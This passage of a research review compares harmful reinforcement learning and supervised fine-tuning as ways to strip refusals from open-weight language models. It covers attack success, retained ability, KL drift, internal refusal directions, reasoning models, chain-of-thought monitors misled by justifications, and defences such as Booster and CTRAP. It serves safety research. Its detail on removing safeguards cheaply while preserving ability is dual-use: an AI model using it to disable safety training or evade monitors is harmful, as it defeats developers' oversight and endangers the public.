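A second experiment by Feng and colleagues provides better evidence for a real difference between the methods. It used LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones alone. On Qwen2.5-7B, harmful RL and one version of harmful SFT had the same learning rate:

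| Qwen2.5-7B with LoRA, equal rates | Attack success | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU-Pro | WMDP-evil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful SFT | 63.6 | 49.6 | 65.2 | 49.7 | 50.9 |
| Harmful RL | 77.6 | 87.8 | 73.2 | 55.9 | 55.0 |

Harmful RL is ahead in every column, and the learning rate alone cannot explain this. Its eight-point lead on MATH is harder to attribute to answering habits than the GSM8K result. On WMDP-evil, however, it leads by only four points, compared with 13 in the main experiment.

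In Liu and colleagues' study, too, harmful RL no longer preserved the models' original accuracy when training used LoRA, though it still lowered accuracy less than harmful SFT did. Average accuracy over their five models fell from 82.0% to 76.1% after harmful RL and to 72.5% after harmful SFT.

The supervised attack may also have used more data. In their main text, Feng and colleagues describe both attacks as using the same dataset, with 4,000 requests for harmful RL, but their appendix gives 15,000 request-and-answer pairs for harmful SFT. The larger figure may be a mistake, because the number of SFT steps they report fits about 4,000 pairs. If it is correct, the supervised models trained on almost four times as many examples, which could explain some of the damage.

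Liu and colleagues say they stopped each attack when the model was most harmful, regardless of accuracy. They describe this as fair because the same rule applied to both attacks. The rule may still put SFT at a disadvantage, because the SFT model's harmfulness peaks early and then declines as the model overfits, meaning that it fits its few examples too closely. The rule is also hard to reconcile with their tuning runs on Llama-3-8B. In those runs, harmfulness peaked after about a third of the training that the SFT model in the main comparison received, and they labelled a run shorter than the main comparison's as overfitted. If the supervised Llama models trained for too long, that could explain part of their lost accuracy.

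### Who wrote the answers

The hardest problem to remove from a comparison of the two attacks is that supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate the length, style, mistakes and explanatory habits of someone else's answers, as well as their willingness to comply. The comparison is therefore also between training on the model's own answers and training on whichever answers the researchers used.

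Feng and colleagues took theirs from BeaverTails, a public collection of questions and answers that people have labelled for safety. Liu and colleagues had theirs written by an uncensored model with 27 billion parameters, over three times the size of the models they attacked.

Both studies tested Qwen2.5-7B, and their results suggest that the damage from SFT can depend heavily on the set-up. In Feng and colleagues' study, SFT at the middle learning rate cut the model's GSM8K score by 56 points. Liu and colleagues also used SFT at that rate, but the model's average accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. GSM8K makes up a third of that average, so a 56-point fall would have lowered it by nearly 19 points unless the model had also become far better at classifying texts.

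The answers are an obvious possible cause, but the studies also differ in the number of examples and in how many times the model saw each one. Neither study varied only the source of the answers, so for now the GSM8K collapse is better evidence about one particular supervised attack than about supervised attacks in general.

Liu and colleagues also had trouble with outside answers when they tried Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one given answer over another. With the uncensored model's answers as the preferred ones, DPO reached only 42% attack success on Llama-3-8B, and the model often repeated the harmful request. They attribute this to the large difference between the preferred answers and the refusals paired with them. They attribute the loss of ability under SFT to overfitting to a few outside examples, which is consistent with their measurements of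 how far each attack shifted the models' outputs.

*Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (2026) found that models kept more of their general helpfulness when their refusals were removed by editing the weights, which involves no reinforcement learning, than when they were trained with a supervised attack. The edited models also made up fewer facts. If weight editing, like harmful RL, preserves ability better than SFT does, then harmful RL's advantage may come less from any special property of reinforcement learning than from the damage SFT does by training models to imitate outside answers.

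### Larger models

Neither head-to-head comparison goes beyond 8 billion parameters. In several 2026 experiments, researchers attacked larger models with RL, but without a supervised attack for comparison. Feng and colleagues raised the attack success rate of Qwen2.5-14B from 1% to 79% on StrongREJECT. They also raised the rate for a reasoning model, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, from 37% to 70%. Russinovich and colleagues attacked models with up to 20 billion parameters, most of which kept their ordinary abilities.

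Huang and colleagues write in *Bait* that harmful RL compromises safety more severely than SFT, but they cite earlier studies for this rather than making the comparison themselves. Their models did almost perfectly on a simple numbers game while becoming more harmful. But that game was part of the training, so the result does not show whether abilities outside the training survived. Liu and colleagues list larger models among the cases still to be verified.

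## Why might reinforcement learning change refusals and little else?

The usual explanation is that harmful RL trains a model on its own responses, whereas harmful SFT trains it on responses from another source. RL makes some of the model's existing responses more likely relative to others, so anything that does not affect the score should change little. Research on ordinary fine-tuning supports this explanation fairly well. There is less direct evidence for harmful RL, and the explanation does not explain why training on one request weakens refusals of so many others.

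### Reweighting and imitation

Suppose a model refuses a certain request 90% of the time. In the remaining cases it complies in one of three styles, and an attacker trains it either with a reward for compliance in any style or on example answers that are all chatty. In the ideal case, the probabilities change like this (in per cent):

| Response | Original | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
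| Refusal | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Compliance, numbered list | 6 | 60 | 0 |
| Compliance, plain paragraphs | 3 | 30 | 0 |
| Compliance, chatty | 1 | 10 | 100 |

Both trained models always comply, but RL kept the original 6:3:1 ratio between the styles, while SFT replaced it. The KL divergence from the original model is log(1/0.1), or about 2.3, after RL and log(1/0.01), or about 4.6, after SFT.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove in *RL's Razor* that if every response scores either 0 or 1, removing the responses that score 0 and keeping the rest in their original proportions gives the smallest possible KL divergence from the original model for a model that always scores 1. They also show that policy-gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO, converge on the closest successful policy the model can represent. The second proof requires conditions that large neural networks do not strictly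 meet, so it describes a tendency and does not guarantee the outcome of a particular training run.

The tendency also depends on what the scorer rewards. A scorer that gives more credit for detail will favour longer answers, so training will change length as well as refusals.

The sample responses that Liu and colleagues published are consistent with the idea that SFT teaches a model to imitate its training answers. After harmful SFT, Qwen2.5-7B and a distilled DeepSeek model both began with "Okay" and restated the request before adding the usual warning. They probably learned this pattern from their training answers, which the same uncensored model had written. After harmful RL, both models went straight to the answer.

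### How far the attacked models moved

Liu and colleagues used KL divergence from the original model to measure how far each attack had shifted the model's outputs, and sequence entropy to measure how varied the outputs were.

| Model | KL, harmful prompts | KL, ordinary prompts | Entropy, harmful prompts | Entropy, ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.63 | 1.98 |
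| After harmful SFT | 0.18 | 0.13 | 2.96 | 2.36 |
| After harmful RL | 0.03 | 0.02 | 3.15 | 2.51 |

Harmful RL moved the model about a sixth as far as harmful SFT did. The RL training objective did not force this, because it had no penalty for moving away from the reference model. But harmful SFT used a much higher learning rate, which probably accounts for some of the difference.

In these measurements, RL changed the model's outputs less overall than SFT did, but the figures do not show that it was more selective. Both attacks moved the model somewhat further on harmful prompts than on ordinary ones, by similar ratios (1.5 for RL and 1.4 for SFT). The underlying values are so small that rounding alone could reverse which ratio is larger.

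The published KL divergences, such as 0.03, must be averages over something smaller than a response, presumably tokens. On Llama-3-8B, the share of requests that received the most harmful kind of answer rose from about 2% to 97%. A change that large requires a KL divergence per response of at least 0.97 × log(0.97/0.02) + 0.03 × log(0.03/0.98), or about 3.7, regardless of how else the responses change.

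The average divergence per token can be small even if the model has completely reversed its decision to refuse. Suppose a response has 300 tokens, and the whole divergence of 3.7 falls on the first few, where the model starts either to refuse or to answer. If every later token is what the original model would have written after that start, the average is 3.7/300, or about 0.012. The measured 0.03 is therefore compatible with a model that has changed its decision to refuse and little else, but it is equally compatible with many slight changes spread through the text. Measuring the divergence at each token would distinguish these two cases.

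Closeness to the original model is therefore no evidence of safety. A developer who accepted any retrained model with a low average KL divergence from the original would accept this one. Penalizing the divergence during training does not solve the problem either, since Russinovich and colleagues kept such a penalty in their training objective and refusals still collapsed.

The entropy results are harder to fit to this explanation. Liu and colleagues say that SFT leaves a model with constrained, stylised outputs, yet SFT raised entropy above the original model's on both harmful and ordinary prompts. RL raised it further, which they attribute to exploration during training. But the two training objectives treated entropy differently, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of learning from the model's own responses. Some increase on harmful prompts is unsurprising, since refusals are formulaic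 and answers vary. That does not explain the increase on ordinary prompts, which was 0.53 after RL and 0.38 after SFT. RL therefore did change ordinary responses in some way, although accuracy hardly fell.

### What the safety-basin plots can show

Liu and colleagues also used a method from Peng and colleagues (2024) to test how random noise in the models' weights affects refusals. They added the noise in steadily larger amounts, along one random direction or a combination of two. At each point, they gave the model 80 harmful requests and counted the responses that contained no refusal phrase.

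With no noise, the original model failed to refuse two of the 80 requests (2.5%). This rate stayed low as the noise grew, then rose sharply once the noise passed a threshold. Peng and colleagues named the region of low rates the safety basin because it looks like a basin on a plot. Harmful SFT shrank the basin, and harmful RL almost removed it, leaving a high rate of compliance throughout the range the researchers tested.

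These plots show that compliance after harmful RL is stable against small random changes to the weights, which do not bring refusals back. They also show that a model can withstand a lot of random noise and still lose its refusals to training. A wide basin therefore gives little protection against an attacker, because training changes the weights in a chosen direction.

The plots do less to explain why RL is more effective. Each is centred on an attacked model that already complies with most requests, so a high plateau partly reflects the attack success rate. The plots also don't measure how hard it would be to restore refusals, because a random direction through a model's billions of parameters will almost never lead back to the original weights.

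When attacks are scored by counting refusal phrases, gibberish also counts as a success because it contains none. Heavy noise can make a model write gibberish, so the walls of the original model's basin may mark the point where the model breaks down, with the loss of refusals as one symptom.

### Forgetting in ordinary fine-tuning

Researchers outside safety call the loss of old abilities during new training catastrophic forgetting. They have compared forgetting under RL and SFT much more carefully than anyone has for harmful training.

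Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They ran dozens of versions each of RL and SFT with different settings and compared the best trade-offs, which avoids most of the doubts about learning rates that affect comparisons of harmful fine-tuning. RL improved the new task while scores on older tasks stayed nearly the same. SFT reached similar scores on the new task only by losing some of the old abilities.

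They then found that the best predictor of how much a model forgot was the KL divergence between the original and the trained model, measured only on the new task. It accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language models, and 96% in a small image-recognition network, where they could run many more experiments. The size of the change in the weights predicted forgetting much less well, accounting for between 34% and 58% of the variation.

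The image network had to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so many different answers were right, as with most requests to a language model. The task was simple enough for Shenfeld and colleagues to calculate which set of correct labels was closest to what the network already did. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL. The content of the training examples protected the old ability, and RL was one way of finding suitable examples.

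Lai and colleagues had earlier attributed RL's advantage to the way it penalizes low-scoring responses. To test this, Shenfeld and colleagues ran a version of RL that reinforced correct responses and ignored wrong ones, and it preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO did. Training on fixed examples of both right and wrong answers caused about as much forgetting as SFT. This is good evidence that the source of the responses matters more than the penalties.

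Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Retaining by Doing*, using Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic, then measured how much their average performance dropped on other tasks, including two sets of safety tests. Both kinds of SFT they tried caused a noticeable drop on average, but RL did not. Removing the KL penalty from RL made little difference, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions.

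One of the two kinds of SFT used correct answers that the model had written before training began. It still caused more forgetting than RL, so training on the model's own text isn't enough unless that text is updated as the model changes. When Chen and colleagues had the model write new answers at the start of each pass through the data, forgetting fell substantially.

Even in theory, RL does not always preserve old knowledge better than SFT. Chen and colleagues simulated training with simple bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. When the model could form only a single curve, RL lost more of its overlap with the old knowledge than SFT did, 0.70 against 0.64. When the model could form two curves, RL moved one of them to the new task and left the other almost untouched, while SFT lost 0.12. Chen and colleagues argue that real language models resemble the second case because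 they already contain many distinct kinds of behaviour.

### Is drift the cause?

Later work supports the finding that RL causes less forgetting than SFT, but casts doubt on total drift as the explanation. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports an RL model that kept more of its old abilities than an SFT model, even though its outputs had moved further from the original model's in KL divergence. The RL model also kept more of its internal circuits, the groups of components that carry out a task together.

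*Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), using a different measure of drift, found that three training runs drifted almost exactly the same amount but caused very different amounts of forgetting. After one SFT run, the model kept 83% of its earlier performance. It kept 95% after a run in which it wrote the text and a teacher model corrected it, and it lost almost nothing after an RL run. The experiment was small, and the RL run was light, improving school mathematics by only 2.4 points. Even so, if drift alone determined forgetting, the three runs should have caused similar amounts of it.

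Liu and colleagues' KL figures are therefore weaker evidence than they seem. Harmful RL produced less drift in their experiment and may well preserve abilities better, but the smaller drift may not be the reason it preserves them.

The effect of SFT also varies with how well the example answers suit the model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a Qwen model and a Gemma model both learned from answers by a larger Qwen model, and the Gemma model forgot much more. The supervised Qwen model beat the RL models on one difficult science test. In the paper's theory, RL strengthens every successful strategy the model already has, while SFT strengthens only the ones in the examples. This could help explain why harmful SFT damaged Qwen2.5-7B so differently in the two head-to-head studies.

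*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) identifies a way in which on-policy training can fail to maintain an old behaviour. If the model rarely shows that behaviour, it may produce no examples of it in a given round, and training cannot reinforce what was not sampled. In harmful RL this would apply to refusals. Once they are rare, they almost never appear among the rollouts, so even a scorer that gave them some credit would have few chances to do so.

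### When the reward has nothing to do with safety

If RL mostly changes what the reward distinguishes, then a reward for correct mathematics should leave refusals alone. Cho, Song and colleagues, in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, an Amazon paper, test this prediction and derive a formula for it. For a given prompt, let $s$ be the probability that a type of response is safe and $g$ the probability that it earns the reward. With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the best possible policy changes average safety by

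$$\Delta = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s, w)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}, \qquad w = e^{g/\beta}$$

where the covariance and the average are taken over the original model's responses. The covariance measures whether safe responses tend to earn more or less reward than unsafe ones. If safety and reward are independent, the covariance is zero and safety does not change.

With the reward used in harmful RL, the same procedure can instead remove most refusals. Suppose the original model refuses 90% of the time, and $\beta$ is such that $w$ is 100 for compliance and 1 for refusal. The average of $w$ is then 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 1, or 10.9, so the new refusal rate is 0.9/10.9, or about 8%.

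Cho and colleagues gave models about 1,400 unsafe prompts before and after training them on harmless data, either mathematics or code. RL lowered the average rate of harmful responses by three percentage points, and SFT raised it by 25.

The average hides increases in harmful answers for some models. On the largest of the five test sets, the harmful rate fell only for the two models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had answered 63% of the prompts harmfully before RL and so had little safety to lose. The rate rose for the other four RL models. The largest of these, with 32 billion parameters, went from 10% to 16%. Two supervised models with the same starting point did much worse, at 28% and 50%.

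But those two supervised models had also learned far more. Their scores on MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems, rose from about 82% to over 91%, while the RL model gained less than one point. A model that has barely changed would be expected to keep most of its refusals. Cho and colleagues show that RL on a harmless reward can leave safety largely intact, but not how much safety would be lost if the RL model learned as much as the supervised models did.

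### Why one request can affect the rest

The formula treats each prompt separately, so responses to a prompt that never appears in training and earns no reward should not change. Training on mathematics should therefore not affect responses to harmful requests, and training on a single request for disinformation should not affect responses to requests about malware. The second prediction is wrong, because GPT-OSS-20B complied with most requests in every category of Sorry-Bench after training on a single disinformation request.

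The formula omits the fact that a neural network uses the same parameters for every prompt. If a model uses shared internal features to refuse many kinds of request, weakening those features is an easy way to earn the reward on one request, but it also weakens the other refusals. Mathematics training does not reward changing those features. Shared features would also explain why a few supervised examples can undo safety training so broadly, so they would account for the breadth of both attacks without implying an advantage for RL.

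Russinovich and colleagues looked for such a shared change in two ways. First, they asked Gemma3-12B to rate how harmful 100 varied requests were, from 0 to 9, before and after training on the one disinformation request. Rather than taking a single answer for each request, they averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave to each digit. The mean rating across all requests fell from 7.97 to 5.96. Ratings fell for 93% of the requests, across all kinds of categories, and rose for 3%.

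Russinovich and colleagues call this a shift in the model's internal perception of harmfulness. But a rating is an output, and training that changes how a model answers harmful requests could also change how it answers questions about them. Ratings of harmless requests, or of an unrelated quality, would help show whether the change is specific to harm. The average rating after training is still well above the middle of the scale. The model still rated most of these requests as fairly harmful but was much more willing to carry them out, which suggests that recognising harm and refusing to assist are at least partly separate.

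In the second test, Russinovich and colleagues searched Gemma2-9B for internal directions that separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, like the direction that abliteration suppresses. They found four in the original model and four in the attacked one, then removed or exchanged them while the model answered 42 harmful requests.

| Change to the model's internal activity | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
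| None | 100% |
| Remove the original model's directions | 28.6% |
| Remove the attacked model's directions | 61.9% |
| Replace the original directions with the attacked model's | 47.6% |

Removing the attacked model's directions reduced refusals, but less than removing the original ones did. Substituting the attacked model's directions for the originals restored some refusals, from 12 of the 42 requests to 20. Russinovich and colleagues conclude that the attack left a structure related to refusal that only partly overlaps with the original.

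They describe the average angle of 29 degrees between the two sets of directions as a significant rotation, but it could equally be called considerable overlap, because random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would be nearly at right angles. Some of the 29 degrees may be measurement error, since each set was estimated from 162 prompts. Estimating the directions twice in the same model would show how much of the angle is error, and removing four random directions would show how much refusals fall when any four directions are removed. As it stands, the test is reasonable evidence, from one model, that harmful RL altered the original refusal mechanism without erasing it.

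Russinovich and colleagues suggest that the attack works on language models like a behavioural switch, exposing abilities the model kept from pre-training. They offer this as a reason the effect spread less in their image generator, where safety training may have partly suppressed the concepts themselves. Turning off refusals does not help a model draw something it cannot represent. The same limit should apply to text. Harmful RL on one request can expose what a language model already knows about other subjects, but it has no obvious way to supply knowledge the model never had.

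## What part does the written reasoning play?

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before it answers, and that text can lead it to refuse or help it plan a harmful answer. In the main experiment on this question, harmful RL was less effective when the model reasoned first. But reasoning is an unreliable safeguard, because reasoning models often start out less safe than ordinary ones and a reward can push the reasoning towards harm or refusal.

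### Attacking one model with and without reasoning

Qwen3-8B has two modes, one that writes a chain of thought and one that answers directly. Liu and colleagues applied harmful RL in each mode, with a reward that depended only on the final answer. Attack success is again the share of answers with the highest possible harm score.

| Qwen3-8B after harmful RL | Attack success | Mean harm score (1 to 5) | Accuracy on ordinary tests |
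|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 69.7% | 4.39 | 86.6% |
| Reasoning off | 91.5% | 4.82 | 85.1% |

When the model reasoned before answering, the attack raised the share of requests that got a fully harmful answer from about 5% to 70%. When the model answered directly, the share after the attack was over 91%. Reasoning therefore weakened the attack but did not stop it. Many of the responses in the remaining 30% were not clean refusals, because their scores must have averaged about 3, halfway between a refusal and full compliance, for the overall mean to be 4.39. Reasoning gave less protection, but still some, when the reward also covered the reasoning.

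Liu and colleagues call the chain of thought a critical defence mechanism, because a safety-trained model uses it to consider the ethics of a request. Another explanation is that training takes effect more slowly when the model reasons. A single score for the answer has to guide the whole response, most of which may be reasoning, and Liu and colleagues note that long reasoning weakens the reward signal. If this explains the 22-point gap, the gap mainly reflects the speed of the attack and is little evidence of ethical deliberation. Testing one attacked model with and without reasoning would help separate the two explanations.

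The result also comes from a single 8-billion-parameter model, with one reported figure for each condition. The gap is too large to be explained by chance in which 820 test requests were chosen, but two training runs with identical settings might differ, and nobody has measured by how much.

### What the attacks did to the reasoning

Liu and colleagues also report that the chain of thought became empty after harmful SFT. After harmful RL it stayed on topic, but it covered how to fulfil the request and no longer addressed whether to do so.

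The published example is a request to the Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 for a tutorial on drug smuggling. The original model reasons that the request is illegal and that it should refuse. The supervised fine-tuned version skips the reasoning and gives the tutorial with a disclaimer. The RL fine-tuned version reasons about how to make the tutorial effective, then writes it without a warning.

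The reasoning is probably empty after SFT because the training answers contained no chain of thought. They came from an uncensored version of Gemma 3, which is not a reasoning model, and a model trained to imitate them would learn to leave out the reasoning. If so, the empty reasoning is a habit copied from the training answers, like the opening "Okay", and not a sign that SFT specifically targets ethical deliberation.

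This also bears on whether the attacks preserve reasoning ability. Neither reasoning model lost accuracy after harmful SFT, which would be surprising if both had stopped reasoning altogether. They may have skipped reasoning only on harmful requests, or the tests may have been easy enough to pass without it. Liu and colleagues do not report how often the reasoning was empty on ordinary problems. If a model no longer reasoned before answering hard problems, it would have lost something that might not show up in their accuracy scores.

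The observation about RL fits how GRPO works, since a score for the answer also changes the reasoning that led to it. But Liu and colleagues support it with examples rather than a count of how often it happens. The model in the published example is also an odd choice to represent ethical deliberation. They label it safety-aligned there, but elsewhere they say it is the only one of their five models without dedicated safety training. It complied fully with 29% of harmful requests before any attack.

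### Reasoning models often start out less safe

In models that nobody has attacked, reasoning looks more like a weakness than a defence. *Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) tested Qwen3-8B with and without reasoning on AttaQ, a set of adversarial questions. Responses are scored from 0 to 1, with higher scores for safer responses. In the deception category, the model scored 0.90 when it answered directly and 0.71 when it reasoned first.

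This is consistent with the Qwen3-8B attack results, because a model can start less safe in one mode and still change more slowly in that mode under training. The mode that started safer on AttaQ ended up more harmful after the attack. But the two studies used different requests and judges, so this reversal needs to be confirmed on a single test.

Some of the difference on AttaQ may come from the reasoning text rather than the answers. Jia and colleagues scored a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on its final answer alone and then on the answer together with the reasoning, and the combined text scored markedly lower. They conclude that unsafe behaviour arises mainly during reasoning. Users who can read the chain of thought may therefore see harmful details that the answer leaves out. But an automated scorer might also mark down reasoning that discusses a dangerous request only in order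 to reject it.

The same distilled model scored 0.35 on deception and 0.37 on harmful information, far worse than the 0.91 and 0.90 scored by Qwen2.5-7B, a standard model of the same size. Jia and colleagues present this as a safety gap between reasoning models and standard ones. But distilled models may never have had much safety training of their own, so the Qwen3-8B comparison is better evidence about reasoning because it uses the same parameters in both modes.

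Distilled models may still have safety behaviour that reasoning training has hidden. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) argues this and reports that light further training brought harmful response rates close to zero on two benchmarks for four reasoning models, including three distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Whether their safety behaviour is missing or hidden, distilled models refuse less even before harmful RL, so they are poor subjects for measuring what it destroys.

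### Two versions of the same model

Mistral's Ministral 3 family includes reasoning models and instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow instructions without long reasoning. Russinovich and colleagues attacked both kinds at two sizes. The table gives the models' results, in per cent, before and after training on the full set of harmful requests. It leaves out the three benchmarks judged by LlamaGuard, which seems to count garbled text as harmful.

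| Ministral 3 version | Sorry-Bench | StrongREJECT | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, instruction-tuned | 30.5 → 98.0 | 7.6 → 76.0 | 85.1 → 74.1 |
| 8B, reasoning | 50.5 → 88.6 | 11.3 → 66.1 | 35.3 → 23.8 |
| 14B, instruction-tuned | 30.2 → 93.2 | 6.4 → 70.4 | 84.8 → 80.1 |
| 14B, reasoning | 75.9 → 97.3 | 25.0 → 64.6 | 54.6 → 35.5 |

Both reasoning versions were less safe than their instruction-tuned counterparts before the attack, which agrees with Jia and colleagues' findings. After it, they scored 6 to 10 points lower than those counterparts on StrongREJECT, which measures harmfulness, and after training on a single request they scored 8 and 12 points lower. This could mean that reasoning gives some protection, as it seemed to in Qwen3-8B. But StrongREJECT also gives lower scores to vague or incomplete answers, and Sorry-Bench shows no consistent difference. At 14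 billion parameters, the reasoning version complied with slightly more Sorry-Bench requests.

The mathematics results are doubtful evidence against the claim that harmful RL preserves reasoning. Both reasoning versions lost about a third of their GSM8K score, while the instruction-tuned ones lost 13% and 6%. But a model built for reasoning should not have scored 35% on school mathematics before the attack when its instruction-tuned counterpart scored 85%. The test probably cut off the reasoning or failed to recognise the final answer, so the later fall may also reflect how the model presented its answers. The 8B reasoning version's score on a general knowledge test rose from 45% to 59% after an attack that taught it no general knowledge, which again suggests a testing problem.

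The other reasoning models in the study retained much more of their mathematical ability. After training on the full set of requests, the three distilled DeepSeek models, the two Qwen3 models and GPT-OSS-20B scored between one point lower and four points higher on GSM8K than before. This is decent evidence that harmful RL can leave a reasoning model's school mathematics intact. It is weaker evidence that long reasoning survives, because GSM8K problems take only a few steps.

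GPT-OSS-20B is the largest reasoning model in these experiments. The rest have 7 to 14 billion parameters, and several are distilled. A larger reasoning model might reason more carefully about a harmful request, or it might plan a harmful answer more competently once training has removed its tendency to refuse. Experiments on small models cannot show which effect would be stronger.

### Rewarding safer reasoning

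Reinforcement learning can also train a reasoning model to refuse harmful requests. Liu and colleagues reversed their reward and trained the distilled DeepSeek model on the same 64 harmful requests they had used in their attacks. Its rate of fully harmful answers fell from 29% to 0.4%. Its accuracy hardly changed, but the rating of its answers to ordinary open-ended questions fell from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10.

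Jia and colleagues studied this use of RL in more detail. They trained three models with REINFORCE++, using a ready-made reward model that scored the reasoning and the answer together. For comparison, they ran SFT on several collections of safe example responses. The RL prompts came from one of these collections, STAR-1, so comparing RL with SFT on STAR-1 varies the training method but not the prompts. The table covers two of the three models.

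| Model and training | AttaQ | AIR-Bench | GPQA-Diamond | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled DeepSeek 7B, original | 0.37 | 0.26 | 49.2 | 46.3 |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 47.5 | 46.9 |
| SFT on SafeChain | 0.37 | 0.25 | 48.5 | 42.6 |
| RL | 0.78 | 0.66 | 49.7 | 49.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 0.73 | 0.40 | 59.5 | 74.2 |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 59.8 | 74.7 |
| SFT on SafeChain | 0.49 | 0.29 | 57.0 | 67.6 |
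| RL | 0.81 | 0.58 | 58.3 | 75.2 |

AttaQ and AIR-Bench measure safety, and safer models score higher. GPQA-Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, and AIME 2024 is a mathematics competition. Both are much harder tests of reasoning than those in most studies of harmful RL.

RL produced the safest version of both these models and mostly preserved their reasoning, but its lead over SFT on STAR-1, the better supervised dataset, was small. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so a three-point gain means solving about one more problem, and on GPQA-Diamond Qwen3-8B did slightly better after SFT on STAR-1 than after RL. The choice of supervised data mattered far more. SFT on SafeChain, which was meant to improve safety, made Qwen3-8B considerably less safe and worse at mathematics.

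The answers in STAR-1 came from DeepSeek-R1. SFT on them raised the distilled DeepSeek model's AttaQ score by 0.39, but raised the score of the third model, IBM's Granite 4.0 Tiny, by only 0.02. Granite has a different design, and Jia and colleagues attribute the gap to how well the examples match what each model would already write. RL, which needs no example answers, made Granite safer than SFT did in most categories of harm. Harmful SFT seems to depend on its example answers in a similar way, so RL's smaller side effects may have the same cause whether the reward favours harm or safety.

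Jia and colleagues measured the distilled model's entropy, or uncertainty, at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", where a chain of thought often changes course. On unsafe prompts, average entropy fell from 0.24 to 0.09 after RL. On competition mathematics, RL barely changed it (3.12 to 3.00), while SFT lowered it to 2.73. They conclude that RL suppresses unsafe exploration and leaves useful exploration alone. The measurements are consistent with this conclusion but do not establish it, because a model certain to comply would also have low entropy.

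The safety tests contained no harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. A model could therefore have improved its AIR-Bench score, which is a refusal rate, partly by refusing too much. The experiments also did not include attacks on the trained models, so it is unknown whether safer reasoning would withstand harmful RL any better than ordinary refusals do.

More recent work focuses on the start of the chain of thought. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a reward that is higher the earlier a model recognises harmful intent. The reward is meant to prevent a safe answer from following reasoning that had already accepted the request. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (2026) reports that steering the first few reasoning steps while the model runs, without retraining, restores much of the safety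 that models handling both images and text lose when RL rewards only task accuracy. Both approaches assume that the early steps largely determine whether the model complies. Steering requires control over how the model runs, so it cannot protect an open-weight model that an attacker is running.

### Can reading the reasoning reveal the training?

If harmful training changes a model's chain of thought, someone reading it might notice. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports some evidence of this in o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. After RL that rewarded incorrect advice, the model's reasoning referred to personas other than ChatGPT, such as a "bad boy" character, on substantially more prompts than after RL that rewarded correct advice. However, only some of the reasoning contained such references, and the training did not reward compliance with harmful requests.

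Harmful RL may leave less obvious traces. In Liu and colleagues' example, the attacked model treats the request as an ordinary task, without adopting a villainous character or commenting on breaking rules. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, found that a small Llama model trained with RL to comply with harmful requests increasingly wrote reasoning that justified doing so. A stronger judge usually recognised these justifications, but a small monitor sometimes accepted them.

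For openly harmful requests, the answer already shows that the model complied, so a monitor gains little from reading the reasoning and may be misled by it. The reasoning should be more useful when the answer looks innocent on its own, but experiments on harmful RL have mostly used openly harmful requests.

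## Why do defences against supervised attacks fail here?

Defences built to stop harmful SFT give little protection against harmful RL. The usual explanation is that they prepare a model for the wrong kind of training, which is probably true of defences that set a trap for the attacker. But some of the others also fail against heavier supervised attacks, and in one direct comparison a defence reduced harm by about as much after an RL attack as after a supervised one.

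Rosati and colleagues ran the earliest tests, in a paper first posted in 2024 as *Defending against reverse preference attacks is difficult* and later retitled *Evaluating defences against unsafe feedback in RLHF*. Liu and colleagues say it showed that training with PPO or DPO can be even more destructive than harmful SFT. Feng and colleagues call the experiments preliminary and say the attacks readily bypassed existing defences. The DPO attack was closer to a supervised one, because DPO learns from fixed pairs of answers.

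### How the defences prepare a model

Most of these defences are extra training that the developer does during safety alignment, before releasing the model. The developer collects harmful requests with harmful answers to stand in for the attacker's data. The loss on this data, $h(w)$, is higher when a model with parameters $w$ assigns lower probability to the harmful answers. Harmful SFT works by lowering this loss.

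RepNoise, also by Rosati and colleagues, trains the model until its internal representations of harmful requests and answers are close to random noise. This should leave later training with little to build on.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, simulate the attack instead. At each stage of safety training, they work out where one step of harmful SFT would take the parameters, $w'$, and then minimise

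$$f(w) + \lambda\,\big(h(w) - h(w')\big)$$

Here $f(w)$ is the loss on safe answers and $\lambda$ is a weight. The term in brackets is the progress an attacker would make in that one step. Keeping it small should slow harmful SFT.

*CTRAP* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also simulates one harmful step, but is meant to make the model collapse after it. The training favours parameters from which a harmful step moves the model towards answering everything with the same word, such as "error". Ordinary fine-tuning moves the parameters in other directions and should not trigger the collapse.

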